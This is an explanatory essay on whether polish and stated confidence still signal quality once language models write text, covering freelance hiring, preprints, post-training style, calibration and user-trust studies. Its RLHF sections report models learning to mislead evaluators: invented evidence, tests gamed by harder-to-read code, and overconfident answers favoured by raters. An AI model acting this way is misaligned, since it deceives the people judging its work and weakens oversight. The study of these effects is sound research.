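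The platform's tool wrote only 17% of the letters in the sample. By a rough calculation, adding 1.36 standard deviations to 17% of letters at random would weaken the link between a letter and the worker's productivity by about a fifth, but employers' response to tailoring fell by half or more. Either many other letters also had help, perhaps from ChatGPT, or employers became more suspicious than the platform's tool alone would justify.

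By 2024, however, employers may have been too trusting. A score one standard deviation higher still helped an applicant 58% as much as it had before ChatGPT. But after allowing for price, reputation and the other things employers could see, the best estimate is that the score's link with five-star completions had dropped to about a quarter of its former strength. That estimate is based on 1,659 hires, and the true figure could be as high as three-quarters. Employers clearly adjusted in the right direction within months, but the evidence can't show whether they adjusted too much or too little.

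Employers probably didn't learn mainly from disappointing hires, because the average employer in Galdin and Silbert's sample posted fewer than two jobs in each period, though some will have posted other kinds of work as well. But employers could see dozens of applications side by side, and a sudden run of long, attentive proposals would have been hard to miss. By the spring of 2023 they had probably also heard of ChatGPT. The councillor with her two bridge reports has far less to compare, so how quickly employers adjusted on Freelancer.com is a poor guide to how quickly she would.

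### Recruiters who did and didn't know

In *Labor market signals* (2026, accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics*), Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues report two field experiments on cover letters in which recruiters reacted differently. In one, recruiters did not know which applicants had access to a language model. Access improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more interview invitations. The improvement was mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. The letters had fewer grammatical errors but were harder to read because the model used longer words.

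This fits the evidence from Freelancer.com, where employers had paid for tailoring and not measurably for clean English. The applicants used the free ChatGPT 3.5, which may have been good at courteous opening paragraphs and less good at explaining why a particular person suited a particular job. Niccolò Zaccaria, one of the researchers, says in SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* that the results are probably conservative for this reason. (SUFE is a university in Shanghai.)

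For the other experiment, Abbas Nejad (2024), in *Cover Letter Evaluations and LLMs*, registered a plan to enlist recruiters through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. When the recruiters learned that applicants had used language models, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves. Evidently they cared how a letter was written as well as how it read. That preference doesn't help recruiters much unless they can find out which letters had help.

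### Did ability itself start to matter less?

Employers might also stop paying for good proposals because they care less who does the job. If a language model writes most of the code, a mediocre programmer may deliver nearly the same product as a good one, so it makes sense to hire the cheaper one. Economists call this commoditization, and it would reduce the value of a signal even if the signal remained just as accurate.

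Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, looked for it on Upwork, another large freelance platform. They followed 49,610 workers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026, nearly two years beyond the end of Galdin and Silbert's data. They used four kinds of information to predict how many contracts each worker would get each quarter: self-description, education and work history, reputation on the platform, and hourly rate. They then divided each worker's predicted demand among the four, and compared occupations such as translation, where language models can speed up many tasks, with occupations where they can speed up few.

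After ChatGPT's release, the contribution of self-description fell by 2.8% in the most exposed occupations relative to unexposed ones, education and work history by 2.4%, and reputation by 2.9%. The contribution of price rose by 1.1%. The changes were still growing at the end of the period. A language model can rewrite a worker's self-description in seconds but can't change their work history or improve their reviews, so Siddiq and Zhang think that easier writing doesn't fully explain the changes.

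These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The four contributions add up to predicted demand, so their total had to fall when demand for workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 7%. A profile also contains information about the worker's occupation, which affects the model's prediction. If fewer people want translations, a profile full of translation work will predict fewer contracts, even if clients compare translators' records exactly as before.

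Siddiq and Zhang's comparison of stronger and weaker workers avoids much of this problem. Before ChatGPT, workers with strong profiles got more contracts than those with weak ones. Afterwards, this gap narrowed by about 6% more in the most exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. In the last year of data the figure was 10%, and demand had also moved towards cheaper workers. Clients seem to have become less willing to pay for a strong record. But Siddiq and Zhang saw each profile only as it stood in March 2026, and their data leave out workers who had closed their accounts by then.

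The two platforms give conflicting evidence about reputation. Galdin and Silbert's estimates show that employers on Freelancer.com gave it more weight after the tools arrived. Cui and colleagues also found, on Freelancer.com, that the link between a worker's review ranking and getting a reply rose by about 5%, though the link with getting an offer did not rise. On Upwork, reputation's contribution fell. The studies differ in the kinds of work they cover, the years and the way they measure importance, and any of these differences could explain the conflict. Employers may also have turned to reviews at first and cared less about them later, as the models took over more of the work.

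On Freelancer.com, good proposals stopped predicting five-star completions, although effort still predicted them. Commoditization can't fully explain this, because if employers had merely stopped caring about ability, good proposals would still have predicted good work.

### Complex prose in scientific papers

The other well-documented case comes from science. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before or without peer review. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from the repositories arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly the social sciences and law).

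Nobody recorded which authors had used a language model, so the researchers inferred it. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. They used the differences to estimate how likely it was that a later abstract had been written with a model's help. After their first flagged abstract, authors' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, relative to similar authors without one. Part of this rise may be an artefact, because an author who happens to be posting more papers also has more chances to be flagged.

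Kusumegi and colleagues measured complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which combines average sentence length with syllables per word, and reversed its sign so that harder prose scored higher. Complexity is only one surface feature of a text, and many readers would consider it a flaw, but before language models it was correlated with success in science. As a stand-in for quality, they used whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

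In all three repositories, preprints with no sign of machine help were still more likely to be published if their writing was more complex. Among preprints flagged for machine help, the link reversed, and the most complex were the least likely to be published. The flagged preprints were also more complex on average. The researchers found the same reversal when they measured word length alone, clauses built on words ending in "-ing", or promotional language.

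A year and a half is a short time to get a paper published, so the outcome partly measures speed. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, where reviewers had scored every paper, accepted or not. Complexity again correlated with higher scores for unflagged papers and lower scores for flagged ones.

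When an editor can't tell which submissions were machine-assisted, whether complex prose is still a good sign depends on how many were and how steep the trend is in each group. Kusumegi and colleagues present the trends separately, so their finding is about flagged papers and doesn't show that complexity has become a bad sign in general.

### Other explanations for the reversal

People who use language models may differ from those who don't. If the only difference were that they had weaker papers, flagged papers would do worse at every level of complexity, but we wouldn't expect the most complex ones to do worst. The link between complexity and how well papers do would reverse only if people with the weakest papers also relied on the model most. That could easily happen, since an author with thin results and a deadline might accept the whole rewritten abstract, while a more careful one might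 take two sentences and edit them. Complexity would then show roughly how much of the abstract the model had written. Kusumegi and colleagues adjust for field and month of posting, but this doesn't account for such differences between authors, and they acknowledge that their results are not causal.

Even if selection were behind the reversal, complex prose in a flagged paper would still give readers a reason for caution. But it wouldn't follow that using a language model makes research worse, or that the same author's paper would have done better without one.

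Random errors by the detector would probably matter less. Wrongly flagging some human-written papers and missing some assisted ones would mix the upward and downward trends, making the two groups look more alike than they are. But the errors are unlikely to be random, because the detector looks only at abstracts and, as the researchers say, almost certainly misses authors who edit the model's text heavily. The flagged papers therefore come largely from people who left the model's wording in place. Authors who used a model more carefully are counted in the supposedly unassisted group, where complex writing still goes with success.

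A harder problem is that reviewers may dislike the style itself. Publication decisions and review scores both come from people who have read the prose. If reviewers had begun to recognise machine-written prose and mark it down, the papers with the most of it would get the worst scores even if the science were just as good. A reviewer might associate long words, "-ing" clauses and promotional language with ChatGPT. The conference data don't rule this out, since those reviewers could have had the same dislike.

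Kusumegi and colleagues interpret the reversal as a sign that complex machine-written language often disguises weak research. It could also reflect reviewers' distaste for that language. To distinguish the two, someone would have to judge the research without seeing the original wording, for instance by having experts assess the methods and results from a plain summary, or by checking later whether the findings replicate. The Freelancer.com evidence is stronger in this respect because employers rated the finished job, usually working code, and had little reason to lower their rating over a paragraph they had read before the work began.

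## Is a model's polished or confident answer more likely to be right?

An employer can try to judge the ability of a freelancer who sends a machine-written proposal, but when a language model answers a question directly, there is no human author to judge. Suppose the councillor skips the engineers and asks a chatbot whether the footbridge can carry the truck. She wants to know whether this particular answer is right, and the same model writes every answer she gets. Spence's reasoning helps her little, because a polished wrong answer takes no more effort to generate than a polished right one, and a model has no clients to lose if she finds the mistake. Polish is evidence that the answer is right only if whatever makes a model's sentences good also tends to make them true.

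### Learning to write and learning facts

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing. After each prediction, they adjust the model slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Almost every sentence in the collection gives the model practice in grammar, and millions of documents give it practice in laying out an explanation. But the strength of one grade of steel may appear in only a few dozen documents, and the load limit of one footbridge in a single council file or nowhere. The model therefore gets far more practice at sounding like an engineer than at giving the correct answer to an engineering question.

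Even if the councillor's bridge never appeared in the training text, some continuations of a sentence about it are more probable than others. After "the maximum safe load is", the most likely continuation is a number and a unit, so she may well get a fluent sentence with an invented figure.

Fluency and knowledge may still be somewhat related. A model trained on little writing about a subject may lack its technical terms as well as its facts, and awkward wording would then be a warning. But grammar and structure carry over from one subject to another much better than facts do. A model can learn from thousands of engineering reports how to write a convincing one about any bridge, but the load limits in those reports don't reveal the limit of a bridge that isn't in them.

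### One polished style for everything

A model that has had only this first training, called a base model, tends to continue a text in whatever style the text began, good or bad. Developers then use post-training, which usually includes example answers to imitate and often RLHF, to make the model follow instructions and behave like an assistant.

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, measured how much post-training changes a model's style. They had base models and their post-trained versions continue the openings of human-written news articles, college essays, opinion pieces, scientific abstracts and stories to about the original length. Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models'. Since machines wrote both sets,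 the detector must have been responding to something other than machine authorship itself.

Part of the difference came from the instructions. The base models received only the opening of the text, while the post-trained ones received it as a request in a chat. The researchers also gave both versions the same bare opening in three pairs of models, and the post-trained version was still detected more often, by 31 to 90 percentage points. They can't say which part of post-training is responsible. It could be the example answers, raters' preferences, safety rules or formatting conventions.

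Anand and colleagues also had another language model compare some of the continuations for grammar, coherence and readability, which a detector doesn't measure. It preferred the post-trained version to the base version 94% of the time, counting ties as half, and human judges in a small check also favored the post-trained version. Nobody checked whether the continuations were true.

The researchers then estimated which pattern of internal activity distinguished a post-trained model from its base version, and removed that pattern as the model wrote. Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 points in 7 of 11 models. The altered models' text was less relevant and less fluent than before the change, but still better than the base models' text on both measures. This suggests that much of the recognisable style can be separated from the other benefits of post-training.

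If a model writes nearly everything in the same polished style, readers can't learn much from polish about whether a particular answer is right. Suppose 98% of a model's answers are polished and 80% are right. Even if every unpolished answer were wrong, a polished one would be right only 81.6% of the time, less than two percentage points above the model's average. Unpolished answers would be a useful warning, but they would make up only one in fifty.

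### Comparing models and judging one model's answers

Someone who collects answers from several models may still find that the polished ones are right more often. Suppose a weak model and a strong model each answer 1,000 questions, and that within each model polish has no connection with being right. The weak model is right 40% of the time and writes polished answers 30% of the time. The strong model is right 90% of the time and writes polished answers 95% of the time.

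| | Polished answers | Right among polished | Unpolished answers | Right among unpolished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 300 | 120 (40%) | 700 | 280 (40%) |
| Strong model | 950 | 855 (90%) | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Both together | 1,250 | 975 (78%) | 750 | 325 (43%) |

In the combined set, polish correlates with being right at 0.35, which would make it a fairly valid cue. But it is useful only as a clue to which model wrote the answer, since 76% of the polished answers come from the strong model and 93% of the unpolished ones come from the weak model. A reader who already knows which model she is using learns nothing more from polish about whether an answer is right.

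This matters because most people use one chatbot at a time. A researcher who pools answers from ten models may correctly report that well-written answers are more accurate, but the councillor would be wrong to apply that result to two answers from the same model. The result would help her if she had found the text on a website and didn't know what wrote it.

The link between polish and correctness across models can also easily disappear. If the weak model's developers train it to write like the strong one, so that 95% of its answers are polished too, polished and unpolished answers in the combined set are both right 65% of the time.

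In 2023, ChatGPT was much better than the models anyone could download, and several groups tried to close the gap cheaply by training downloadable models on ChatGPT's answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained their own imitations to see what such models learned. About 70 paid raters compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and rated around 70% of the best imitation's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

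But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the imitations did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse, even when they were trained on more of ChatGPT's answers. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation both explained a machine-learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct, but the imitation's was entirely wrong.

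This doesn't quite prove that polish fooled the raters. The accuracy figures come from tests that didn't use the raters' prompts, so the imitations may have done better on those prompts. The imitations had also become much better at following instructions, which is a real improvement. But the experiment does show that a model can acquire a better model's style without acquiring its knowledge. Still, when Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 of ChatGPT's question-and-answer pairs about the kind of facts found in Wikipedia, it became much more accurate on similar questions.

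### When a model gives a number for its confidence

A confident tone is part of polish, and a model may use it in every answer. But users can ask a model for the percentage chance that its answer is right. That number can change from one answer to the next while the style stays the same, so it could be informative even for someone who uses only one model.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence in their answers to six sets of questions, including science trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles from law-school entrance tests. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. Higher stated confidence was strongly associated with being right, so users would usually have benefited from treating it as a rough guide.

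The errors followed a pattern that psychologists also find in people. Confidence was too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, because it changed less than accuracy did. Michael and colleagues show this most clearly with a test in which the model is given a person's sex and current age and guesses how old the person will be at death. The model also states how likely its guess is to be within a certain number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34%, while the true probability, from official life tables, was about 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, average confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%.

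On this test, the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.48 for the others. The 0.94 is impressive, but the test favors the models. Anyone can tell from the question how hard it is, because a 20-year margin is obviously safer than a one-year margin. Comparing stated confidence with life tables also removes the luck that determines whether any single guess is right. A model could do very well on this test and still give no warning when it has the wrong steel grade.

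Comparing confidence between models would have been misleading. Claude Haiku 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost equally accurate on the life-expectancy test, at 53% and 54%, but their average confidence was 80% and 53%. A user who asked both and believed the more confident one would have been relying on a difference in how much confidence the models usually express.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, October 2026) tested mostly newer models and found that their confidence was a much less reliable sign of accuracy. Six models were asked to match three short handwritten exam answers about happiness to their authors (a 17-year-old boy, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man) and to state their confidence in each match. Across about 670 sessions, confidence had a weak positive correlation with being right for only one model, Claude Fable 5 (0.12). There was no detectable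 correlation for two models and a negative correlation for the other three, from −0.14 to −0.27. Those three tended to be slightly more confident when they were wrong.

The differences between models were far larger. When Lee gave no information about where the answers came from, DeepSeek V4 averaged 88% confidence but was right 23% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing. Claude Fable 5 averaged 67% confidence and was right 94% of the time. After learning the true authors, DeepSeek V4 also wrote the most self-critical explanations. It mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114, while no other model did so in more than 18. Its articulate explanations of its mistakes were evidently no better a sign of good judgement than its high confidence.

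But the task used only three texts, on one topic and in one language, and Lee presents it as a case study and doesn't claim that the error rates hold for other writing. The texts also go against expectation, because the teenager's answer is formal and cautious while the oldest author writes about hockey tickets. Older people probably do write more formally in general, so a model that judges age by formality will be most confident about the texts that are most clearly formal or informal, and in this set those are often the misleading ones. The same model might look quite well calibrated on a hundred ordinary texts.

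Confidence also had a much better chance of being useful in Michael and colleagues' study, which used thousands of questions of widely varying difficulty, than in Lee's, which repeated the same three items hundreds of times. A model's confidence can be lower on harder questions without showing which of several equally hard questions it got wrong. Suppose a chatbot states 95% confidence for simple arithmetic and is right 98% of the time, and states 80% for load limits and is right half the time. Its confidence is correctly higher for arithmetic than for load limits. But if the councillor asks only about load limits, every answer comes with the same 80%, and she can't tell which answers are wrong.

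### How raters' preferences get into a model

Because people can't rate every answer a model produces in training, developers using RLHF usually collect a limited number of ratings and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers raters will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to choose the more assured of two answers when they can't check the facts, the reward model will score assured answers higher, and the language model will become more assured. Training can also change a model's tone much more easily than it can supply a fact the model lacks.

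This can remove any link between polish and correctness within a single model's answers, much as writing tools weakened the link for human writers. A model may at first polish its right answers more often than its wrong ones. If raters reward polish until the model polishes nearly all its answers, right or wrong, the model is no less accurate than before, but polish is now little help to users in judging which answers are right.

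Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that raters behaved as this argument assumes. They instructed several models to answer either authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable, or cautiously and with uncertainty. One group of paid raters scored the answers for overall quality, another marked errors, and a third judged how assertive and complex the answers were. When the researchers checked a sample themselves, they found that the raters had missed many factual errors, more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. More assertive answers also tended to get higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68).

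That correlation doesn't show that assertiveness caused the high scores, as Hosking and colleagues acknowledge, because better answers may also sound more assertive. The missed errors are stronger evidence because the researchers could compare the raters' judgments with their own check, although they knew what they were looking for when they did it. The same check found fewer factual errors in answers that used more complex language. Complexity was therefore a somewhat informative cue, but the raters, who were swayed by assertiveness, barely changed their estimates of factual errors in response to it.

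The study provides little evidence about RLHF itself. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Command 52B, for which Cohere had used raters' scores in a different way. The two models also differ in size, training data and much else. Two of the three researchers worked for Cohere, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

### A disputed experiment on RLHF

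Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) tried to measure the effect directly by having people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and another wrote short programs. To train the first, the researchers used two reward models in separate experiments, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. To train the second, they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because the students judging the code mostly relied on simple tests. Evaluators had three minutes per question and ten per program, and earned more for correct judgements.

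| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues report that RLHF barely changed the model's accuracy in any of the three experiments. On the passages, the trained model gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its programs became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate parts, so the students relied on running tests, which the wrong programs often passed. Evaluators approved more wrong answers in both cases, although only the passage arguments had become more polished.

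The passage results are now in serious doubt as evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found what they describe as major bugs. In training, the model judging the arguments was not given the story that the question was about, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it. The software also cut the stories so short that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, the model writing the answers did not have enough of the text to find the right one. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. Wen has defended the set-up as realistic.

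If the critics are right, the experiment shows what happens when a model can gain approval only by sounding convincing. That is useful to know because a model is in a similar position whenever a question is beyond its knowledge and raters can't check its answer. But most developers would try to give a model the information it needs, and the size of the effect in that case is unknown. Chandna and colleagues question whether this experiment demonstrated that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, though they say they don't question the general claim.

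### Reducing misplaced confidence

Comparing models before and after post-training gives better evidence that it affects confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, did this for six downloadable models, using multiple-choice exam questions. They took each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the four options, rather than asking it for a number. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in a chat format widened the gap by another 2.7 points.

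Post-training includes more than RLHF, so this doesn't show that raters' preferences were responsible. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite 2025 research by Jixuan Leng and others, who found that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are right. We would expect this fault from the argument about raters, and Leng's group proposed correcting it by calibrating the reward model. Other researchers cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues blame the example answers and machine-generated training data, and the cause may well differ between models.

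Models also state more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed identical answers either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. Confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked. For GPT-5.2 the difference was 8 to 22 points. The researchers therefore suggest showing a model its answer as if the user had written it, which reduced overconfidence without retraining.

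However, lower confidence doesn't necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones any better. In the main experiment the researchers asked about all four options for every question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowered confidence across the board would have improved calibration. The effect went in the same direction on mathematics problems and open-ended questions, so it probably doesn't depend on the multiple-choice format. But the results don't establish that the user's version gives a clearer warning about a particular mistake.

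In Lee's study, accuracy at matching the exam answers rose from 25% with GPT-4o, from 2024, to 63% with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, while average confidence fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was therefore almost equal to its accuracy, but its confidence in individual matches had no detectable relationship with whether they were correct. It also declined to guess in 15 sessions, sometimes writing that nobody can reliably infer an anonymous author's age or gender from a short text.

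## Do readers and raters still take polish as evidence, and how far off are they?

Employers on Freelancer.com could compare dozens of proposals, but someone who asks a chatbot a question sees only one answer, often on a subject she doesn't know, and has little reason to change how she reads. To test how well such readers judge answers, researchers ask them how likely an answer is to be right and compare their estimates with how often the answers are right.

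### Expecting too much and failing to tell answers apart

Suppose the councillor asks a chatbot five questions about bridges and writes down how likely she thinks each answer is to be right. She gives 90%, 80% and 70% to the three answers that are right, and 85% and 60% to the two that are wrong. Her estimates average 77%, but only 60% of the answers are right. Her calibration gap, expected accuracy minus actual accuracy, is 17 percentage points.

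Her discrimination is measured by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and counting how often she gave the right one the higher estimate. She did so in four of the six pairs, a score of 0.67. Statisticians call this score the area under the curve, or AUC. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect judge scores 1. Lowering all five estimates by 17 points would close her calibration gap but leave her AUC at 0.67.

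A calibration gap of zero can hide large mistakes. Suppose a reader estimates that 90% of the answers in one set are right and 50% in another set of the same size, when the true figure for both is 70%. Her average estimate is exactly correct, but she is 20 points too high on the first set and 20 points too low on the second. Researchers therefore often use expected calibration error, which groups similar estimates, measures how far each group's average estimate is from its accuracy, and averages those distances. For this reader, it is 20 points.

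### What users think a model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured both kinds of misjudgement in 301 people in the United States. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. In the first experiment, every answer came with the explanation the model gave by default. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini, which the paper mostly calls GPT-4o, gave short answers to trivia questions.

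The researchers also recorded the probability each model internally assigned to its answer, which users normally don't see. These probabilities provide a standard for comparison because they show how well readers could have judged which answers were right with access to them.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were right | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| Calibration error of the model's internal probability (points) | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
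| Calibration error of readers, default explanations (points) | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| AUC of the model's internal probability | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC of readers, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

On the exam questions, readers mostly overestimated how often the models were right. For all three models, readers were only a little better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities separated the two much better, so the explanations left out useful information.

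Participants in the exam experiments chose their own answers after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so overriding the model did not improve accuracy.

### Longer explanations and more confident ones

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write nine versions of the explanation for each answer, combining three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Its briefest ones stated only the answer and the level of confidence, in about nine words. Each participant saw only one version of any question.

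Readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement. The answer was the same in every version, so the extra trust had no basis. Longer explanations also didn't help readers spot mistakes. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, which the researchers interpreted as evidence of no real effect.

Readers also gave lower estimates when the model wrote that it was not sure than when it wrote that it was sure. This would be sensible if models wrote "I am sure" mainly when they were likely to be right. To test that case, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that.

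In the matched judgements, readers' AUC rose to 0.69 for GPT-3.5, 0.65 for PaLM 2 and 0.69 for GPT-4o mini, and their calibration error fell to 15.0, 22.5 and 11.1 points respectively. In lens-model terms, readers relied on the model's tone as before, but their judgements improved because tone had become a more valid cue to whether an answer was correct.

The researchers got these gains by selecting trials afterwards, and nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence. They also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results in the same data, which makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be with new readers. But the average AUC across all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5 was still 0.65.

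Better judgement about the model did not help participants answer correctly more often, because they rarely knew a better answer. It would be more useful to someone with another option. If the councillor can tell that a load limit is doubtful, she can pay an engineer to check it.

### Patients and doctors

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, studied readers with a harder task, because laypeople can rarely test medical advice. They took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians then marked the accuracy of each GPT-3 answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no". Based on their combined marks, 56% of the answers were classed as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy.

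The researchers selected 30 answers of each kind and 30 by doctors. About 100 people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them, scoring trustworthiness and completeness out of five.

| Average rating by lay readers | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| How well they understood it | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
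| Trustworthiness | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers rated the high-accuracy answers significantly above the doctors' on validity, trustworthiness and completeness. The low-accuracy answers also scored higher than the doctors', but chance could explain those differences, so the study doesn't show that people prefer bad machine advice to a doctor's. Readers accepted 95% of the high-accuracy answers as valid, and 87% of the low-accuracy ones, which physicians had doubted. If we treat "valid" and "not valid" as a high and a low estimate, those rates amount to an AUC of about 0.54.

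Some of the answers labeled "low-accuracy" may have been better than that label suggests. An answer could get this label with three marks of "maybe" and one of "yes", so some may have been merely questionable. The physicians who set the labels also seem to have known that a model had written the answers. When three of them later rated the doctors' replies, they scored GPT-3 well below the doctors, but six other physicians who did not know the sources found no significant difference.

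Polish may explain part of the readers' preference. The three groups of answers did not differ significantly in length, or in readability on a standard formula, but readers still found GPT-3's easier to understand. The formula is based on syllable counts and sentence lengths, so it doesn't measure spelling or whether instructions are muddled. In one published example, a doctor's advice on taping fingers has several misspellings and runs its steps together, while GPT-3's is clean and orderly. But doctors and GPT-3 also gave different advice, so comparing their answers can't isolate the effect of polish. Readers barely distinguished GPT-3's better answers from its worse ones, which is a more useful comparison because the same model wrote both in much the same style.

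Two further experiments, each with about 100 new people, were about the source of the answers. Readers who had to guess whether a doctor or a model had written an answer were right about half the time. Readers trusted GPT-3's high-accuracy answers more when they were labelled as a doctor's than when they were labelled as AI's, but the label made no clear difference for low-accuracy answers.

### Programmers and wrong answers

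Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022, days after its release. According to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*, moderators complained that too few of the answers were correct and that the wrong ones looked authentic. The Decoder reported that users had posted thousands of ChatGPT answers. The site had always had bad answers, but long ones used to take time to write, and volunteers now had to read each one closely to find the mistake.

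In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) later put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT and compared its answers with those of human programmers. Of ChatGPT's answers, 52% contained errors and 77% were needlessly long. But 98% of its code examples followed the rules of the programming language, so a reader who looked only for badly formed code would have found almost nothing wrong. The mistakes lay mostly in the logic or in how the code used other software.

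Twelve programmers then compared pairs of answers, one by ChatGPT and one by a person. They failed to spot wrong answers 39% of the time, even though they could search the web and all of them ran at least some of the code. Seven said that a clear, thorough or insightful explanation had convinced them that a wrong answer was right.

But participants preferred the human answer in 65% of comparisons and rated human answers as more correct on average, so polish did not override everything else. The 39% figure is rough because there were only twelve participants. The paired answers also differed in length, content and tone, and participants could usually tell which was ChatGPT's. The only evidence that polish was responsible comes from participants' own accounts of what convinced them.

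Kabir and colleagues tested ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. Later models are much better at programming, so the 52% error rate reflects ChatGPT in early 2023. The 39% measures how often readers missed errors, and better models don't automatically lower it. The remaining mistakes may well be harder to notice.

### Do explanations persuade or inform?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested newer kinds of explanation on people who could follow an argument but not check it. They recruited people who had finished high school and showed them hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person judged four right and four wrong answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. About 25 people saw each kind of explanation.

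| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

(The rates for wrong answers follow from the other figures that Palod and colleagues report.)

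They conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade readers, but that only arguments on both sides help them tell right answers from wrong. The evidence for this is less clear than they suggest. An argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by only 5, but with roughly 100 wrong answers in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The model's full reasoning also led to as many correct judgements as arguments on both sides. The safer conclusion is that readers accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they saw, and never did much better than guessing.

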